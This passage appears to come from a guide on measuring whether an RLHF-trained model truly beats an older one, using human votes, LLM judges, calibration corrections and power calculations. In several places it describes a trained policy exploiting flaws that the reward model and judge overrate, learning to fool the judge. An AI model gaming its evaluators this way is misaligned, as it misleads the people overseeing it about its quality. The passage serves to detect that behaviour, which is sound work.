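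Paid raters sometimes click at random, so survey researchers mix in "golden questions" with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions whose answer is nearly certain and whose format matches the rest of the task. In their experiments on the survey site Prolific, these questions revealed raters' behavior better than traditional attention checks did. They used a reward model to help choose the questions, which would be risky here because a team that used the reward model that trained the policy might dismiss raters who notice that model's mistakes.

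The team should save several checkpoints during the run and have both the judge and the raters compare each one's answers with the old model's, because rating only the final model would miss a rise and then a fall in the human win rate. Suppose the judge's win rate climbs from 54% to 58%, 60% and 62%, while the human win rate goes from 53% to 56%, 54% and 49%. The policy has probably begun to exploit something that both the reward model and the judge overrate.

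It is best to collect all these ratings at once. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relies on expert evaluators, warns that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers. If the team rated the early checkpoints in spring and the late ones in autumn, it could mistake a change of raters for a change in the model.

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and the software should randomly choose which answer appears on the left. If people pick the left answer 60% of the time when the answers are equally good, a model whose answers always appear on the left will win 60% of comparisons against an equally good model. With random placement, it will win 50%. LLM judges can also favor one position, so they need random placement too.

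The team also needs a rule for ties. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the judge could declare a tie, and human raters should have that option if many answers are equally good. Suppose the new model wins 45% of comparisons, loses 35% and ties 20%. Its win rate is 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 56% if the team leaves ties out, and 45% if only outright wins count. The team should choose a rule before it sees any votes and apply the same rule to the judge.

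Finally, the team decides in advance which single comparison will test the claim, how many votes to collect, and on what grounds to exclude a rater. Making these choices after seeing the votes makes a false positive more likely. If a team tests five checkpoints that are all as good as the old model, it has about a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level, assuming independent results. If it tests a single checkpoint but checks the votes at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 14%.

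### How many votes the team needs

The number of votes depends mostly on the size of the gain the team wants to detect. For a true win rate w, tested against 50%, the usual approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × w(1 − w) / (w − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a 55% win rate, this gives 7.85 × 0.2475 / 0.0025, or about 780 comparisons. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the general formula and versions for other designs.

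Detecting a 62% win rate would take about 130 comparisons, and detecting a 52% win rate would take about 4,900. If the true win rate were 55%, a team that accepted the judge's 62% and planned for 130 comparisons would have only about a 21% chance of detecting it.

The formula assumes independent votes. If ten people rate the same pair of answers, their votes tend to agree because they are reacting to the same text. With m votes per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the team needs more votes by a factor of

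1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 780 votes needed become about 2,180. These must come from more prompts, because the same 78 prompts can give a result no more precise than 78/0.2, or 390, independent votes would, however many people rate them.

Repeated raters cause the same problem, because someone who likes long answers will keep voting for them. If ten raters judge 78 pairs each, a correlation of 0.02 between votes from the same rater multiplies the number of votes needed by about 2.5. The most efficient way to estimate a win rate is therefore to use many prompts with one vote each, and many raters with a few votes each. If the team does repeat prompts or raters, it should calculate the error bars by resampling whole prompts or whole raters, not single votes.

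### Correcting the judge

The team already has thousands of verdicts from the judge and would like to use them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

p = (q + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1)

- p is the share of pairs in which people prefer the new model.
- q is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the new model.
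- s₁, the sensitivity, is how often the judge picks the new model when people do.
- s₀, the specificity, is how often the judge picks the old model when people do.

The new model's wins with the judge include pairs where people also prefer the new model and pairs where the judge is mistaken, so q = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − s₀). Solving for p gives the correction formula. To estimate s₁ and s₀, the team needs a calibration set, a sample of pairs that both people and the judge have compared.

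Suppose the team calibrated the judge on answers from an early checkpoint and found s₁ = 0.85 and s₀ = 0.75. The corrected win rate is then (0.62 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1), or 61.7%, close to the judge's 62%. But further training may have taught the new model to write answers whose faults the judge misses. If s₀ is only 0.60 on the new model's answers and s₁ is unchanged, the corrected win rate is 48.9%.

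| | Calibrated on early outputs | Calibrated on the new model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, s₁ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity, s₀ | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Judge's win rate if people were evenly split | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Human win rate when the judge's is 62% | 61.7% | 48.9% |

The same 62% can therefore mean a large gain or none, so the team has to recalibrate the judge on the optimized policy's outputs. Simple agreement shows the problem less clearly, because it falls only from 81% to 72% between the two columns. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge that agrees with the truth 80% of the time can still be off by up to 20 percentage points in either direction.

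Lee and colleagues' method remains valid when the true win rate differs between the calibration and test sets, as long as s₁ and s₀ stay the same. They consider this plausible because evaluators usually keep the same judge and instructions. But RLHF changes the answers being judged, which makes the assumption less plausible.

A judge's error rates can differ greatly depending on which model's answers it grades, even when the models are ordinary ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which LLM judges graded answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The quantity s₁ + s₀ − 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

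Correcting both models with one shared calibration put Gemma 33 points *behind*, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Calibrating each model separately removed this false certainty, but the interval, from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, was too wide to be useful. In math, where the two models were almost tied, a shared calibration put Gemma 9 points behind, although the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between them. Nobody had trained either model to score well with these judges, so the errors could be larger for a policy after RLHF.

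To calibrate the judge, the team should use a random sample of the pairs its claim covers, not the most interesting ones. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, point out that a judge's errors may cancel out in one mix of comparisons but not in another.

Correcting a judge for a suspected bias such as length does not remove the need for human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. In that collection, human scores also rose with length, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

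### What the correction costs in precision

The correction removes bias but magnifies noise because it divides by s₁ + s₀ − 1. With 5,000 judge verdicts and 200 human-labeled pairs for calibration, the corrected 61.7% has a margin of error of about 9 points. Using only the 200 human labels would give a margin of about 7 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They estimated the error rates of seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the human votes alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must agree with people more than 85% of the time for the correction to improve precision.

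Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, published in January, turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. It asks whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. In the team's case, a failure is a pair in which people prefer the old model, and the limit is 50%. The test converts this into a limit for the judge's verdicts and then tightens it to allow for uncertainty:

judge's limit = (1 − s₁) + (s₁ + s₀ − 1) × 0.5 − 1.645 × standard error

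The standard error includes the uncertainty from sampling the judge's verdicts and from estimating s₁ and s₀. The factor of 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model at 5%. With 5,000 verdicts and 100 human-labeled pairs of each kind, the judge's win rate must exceed 59.8% under the early calibration, so the new model passes with 62%. Calibrating on the new model's own outputs raises the threshold to 67.6%, so the model fails.

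The team has only rough estimates of the judge's error rates, which adds about 5 points to each threshold. Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss of power, relative to a test that uses the exact error rates, the "oracle gap". Their test is also less powerful than some versions of prediction-powered inference, but it shows how the judge goes wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's error rates into its estimate, and lets them vary between groups of outputs.

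### Combining a few human votes with many judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human votes and uses the judge only to adjust for which pairs people happened to rate:

estimate = human win rate on rated pairs + λ × (judge's win rate on unrated pairs − judge's win rate on rated pairs)

Suppose people rate 500 random pairs and each model wins half of them. The judge picks the new model in 63% of those pairs and in 62% of 5,000 others. The rated pairs were apparently a little more favorable to the new model than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate drops to 50% + (62% − 63%), or 49%. The judge's bias towards the new model affects both of the judge's win rates equally and cancels out, so s₁ and s₀ don't have to match those from an earlier model, but the human votes must come from a random sample of the new model's comparisons.

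The original method, from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), always uses λ = 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the smallest margin of error. For a judge with s₁ = 0.85 and s₀ = 0.60, the best λ is about 0.44, which gives an estimate of 49.6% with a margin of 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 points for the human votes alone. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to people's, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would be almost exactly the human win rate.

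In every example in the original paper, treating machine predictions as true data produced an interval that missed the true value. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) independently found that prediction-powered intervals contained the true value as often as they should.

By Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb, a large supply of judge verdicts reduces the number of human votes needed by a fraction about equal to the square of the judge's correlation with those votes. In the study designed to detect a 55% win rate, a judge with s₀ = 0.75 would reduce the 780 votes to about 500, and one with s₀ = 0.60 would reduce them to about 610. A judge therefore saves fewer votes once the policy has learned to fool it.

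Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method that samples pairs at random can cut the number of human labels by more than half. For example, if a model gets 90% of questions right and 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct, the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, so its verdicts are a poor guide to how many mistakes the model made.

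For a win rate, the proof applies only when the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the new model's win rate. The team's judge has 80% agreement and the new model's win rate is 55%, so the proof doesn't strictly cover this case. But if people are about evenly split between the two models and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge has to agree with people on 85% of pairs to save half the labels, so the team's judge would still save less than half.

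Disagreement between people also limits the savings. Suppose each pair gets one vote, votes divide about evenly overall, and two random raters agree on a share A of pairs. Even a judge that predicted exactly what share of raters would prefer each answer could save at most 2A − 1 of the labels. The InstructGPT labelers agreed about 73% of the time, which would limit the savings to about 46%, so the team would still need at least about 420 human votes.

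In practice, model judges usually saved less than half of the human labels. When GPT-4 judged in place of experts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the savings came close to half for some models but never reached it. On a multiple-choice test, the savings exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

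### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Researchers often justify an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. That figure means little unless they also report how often people agree with each other. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) gives both. Its judges agreed with two human annotators on 88% of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93%.

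Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a formal test. At least three people label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are often enough. The test then proceeds as follows:

1. Leave out one person, and check on each item whether that person or the LLM agrees better with the others. Ties count for both.
2. Test whether the LLM does at least about as well as the person overall. The LLM gets an allowance for being cheaper, from 10 percentage points against crowdworkers to 20 against experts.
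3. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests.
4. Accept the LLM as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the people.

When the researchers could vary the prompt, at least one of six LLMs passed on nine of ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, the closest of the ten to an RLHF comparison. GPT-4o matched the majority verdict of the MT-Bench experts in 68% of cases. Those experts agreed with one another only 66% of the time, with ties allowed, and such disagreement makes it hard for any judge to pass. The six LLMs are also now old, so a current model might do better.

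In most RLHF projects, each rater sees different pairs. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) adapts the test to this. It repeatedly replaces one human label per item with the LLM's and checks whether agreement within the group gets worse. About 100 items are often enough. LLMs passed in roughly half of the setups that used real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

A judge that passes either test is about as good as one more rater *on the answers in the test*. If those answers came from ordinary models, the result may not hold for a policy after RLHF. One judge also cannot replace a varied group of raters, because the raters' separate mistakes partly cancel out, while the judge's tend to repeat.

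### Do the votes measure anything stable?

All these methods treat human votes as the truth. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that many votes don't express a preference. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no settled opinion and replied anyway. People also choose differently when a treatment is described as having "90% survival" rather than "10% mortality", although the facts are identical.

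Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar problems in two datasets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms. They found that raters' inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions and did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept some of the objections to this argument. They agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than stating an abstract opinion. Inconsistent votes can also be informative, since somebody who picks the same answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that this doesn't help when a rater has no preference, or when votes follow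 irrelevant features such as the order of the answers.

The 18.6% figure also needs a baseline, which is the share of verdicts that would flip if the researchers removed the same number of raters at random. If five raters split three to two, removing two of them can reverse the verdict even if those two were perfectly consistent. The figure may overstate the problem for everyday requests, because it concerns harmfulness, which people often disagree about.

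The effect of unstable judgements depends on the kind of instability. Random votes pull a win rate towards 50%, so they can hide a real gain but can't create one. If people truly prefer the new model in 60% of pairs but cast 30% of their votes at random, the measured win rate is 57%, and the team needs about twice as many votes to detect the gain.

The team can estimate how common random votes are by showing some raters the same pairs about a week later, with the sides swapped. If each vote had a 30% chance of being random and raters otherwise chose consistently, they would repeat their choice about 75% of the time.

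The wording of the question can create a false gain by pushing raters' votes in one direction. To check for this, the team can ask a random half of the raters which answer is more helpful and the other half which one they would rather rely on. If the new model wins 60% of comparisons with the first wording and 50% with the second, any claim that people prefer it would have to specify which question they were asked.

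Raters can also be consistent in their own answers but interpret the question differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Repeating the question won't reveal this. The team could ask about each quality separately, or ask some raters to explain their choices. If the new model is more supportive but less informative, its overall win rate will depend on how many raters care most about support.

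### When to use something other than votes

Preference votes are the right measure for qualities that readers can judge for themselves, such as tone, clarity or whether a joke works, but a poor one for whether a medical explanation is correct. Raters with little time have approved many convincing wrong answers. To check factual claims of this kind, the team needs experts with enough time and access to sources.

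Expert votes cost more than ordinary ones, but the team can combine the two. Dorner and colleagues point out that their results apply to any imperfect evaluator, including crowdworkers. Experts could therefore rate a random sample of pairs while crowdworkers rate many more, and prediction-powered inference would use the crowd's votes in place of the judge's. The same limits on savings apply, so the experts would still have to rate a substantial share of the pairs.

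If a program or a reference solution can check an answer, the team should use that instead of human votes. Both models should answer the same questions, because this makes small differences much easier to detect. Suppose the old model gets 70% right and the new one 73%. With separate sets of questions, the team would need about 3,550 questions per model to detect the difference. If both models answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 10% of the questions, about 860 are enough. Votes on clarity are still useful, because a correct answer can come with a confusing explanation.

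Users can judge some answers, such as advice on a purchase or a repair, only later. The two shopping chatbots, for example, got similar immediate ratings, but very different shares of their buyers later regretted the purchase. The team can randomly assign consenting users to the old or new model and later ask whether the repair held or whether they kept the product. Detecting a fall in regret from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250 users per model.

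These users must also be willing to reply. If satisfied users answer the follow-up more often than unhappy ones, both models will look better than they are. If reply rates also differ between the models, the worse model can come out ahead. Records such as product returns or repeat repairs partly avoid this problem.
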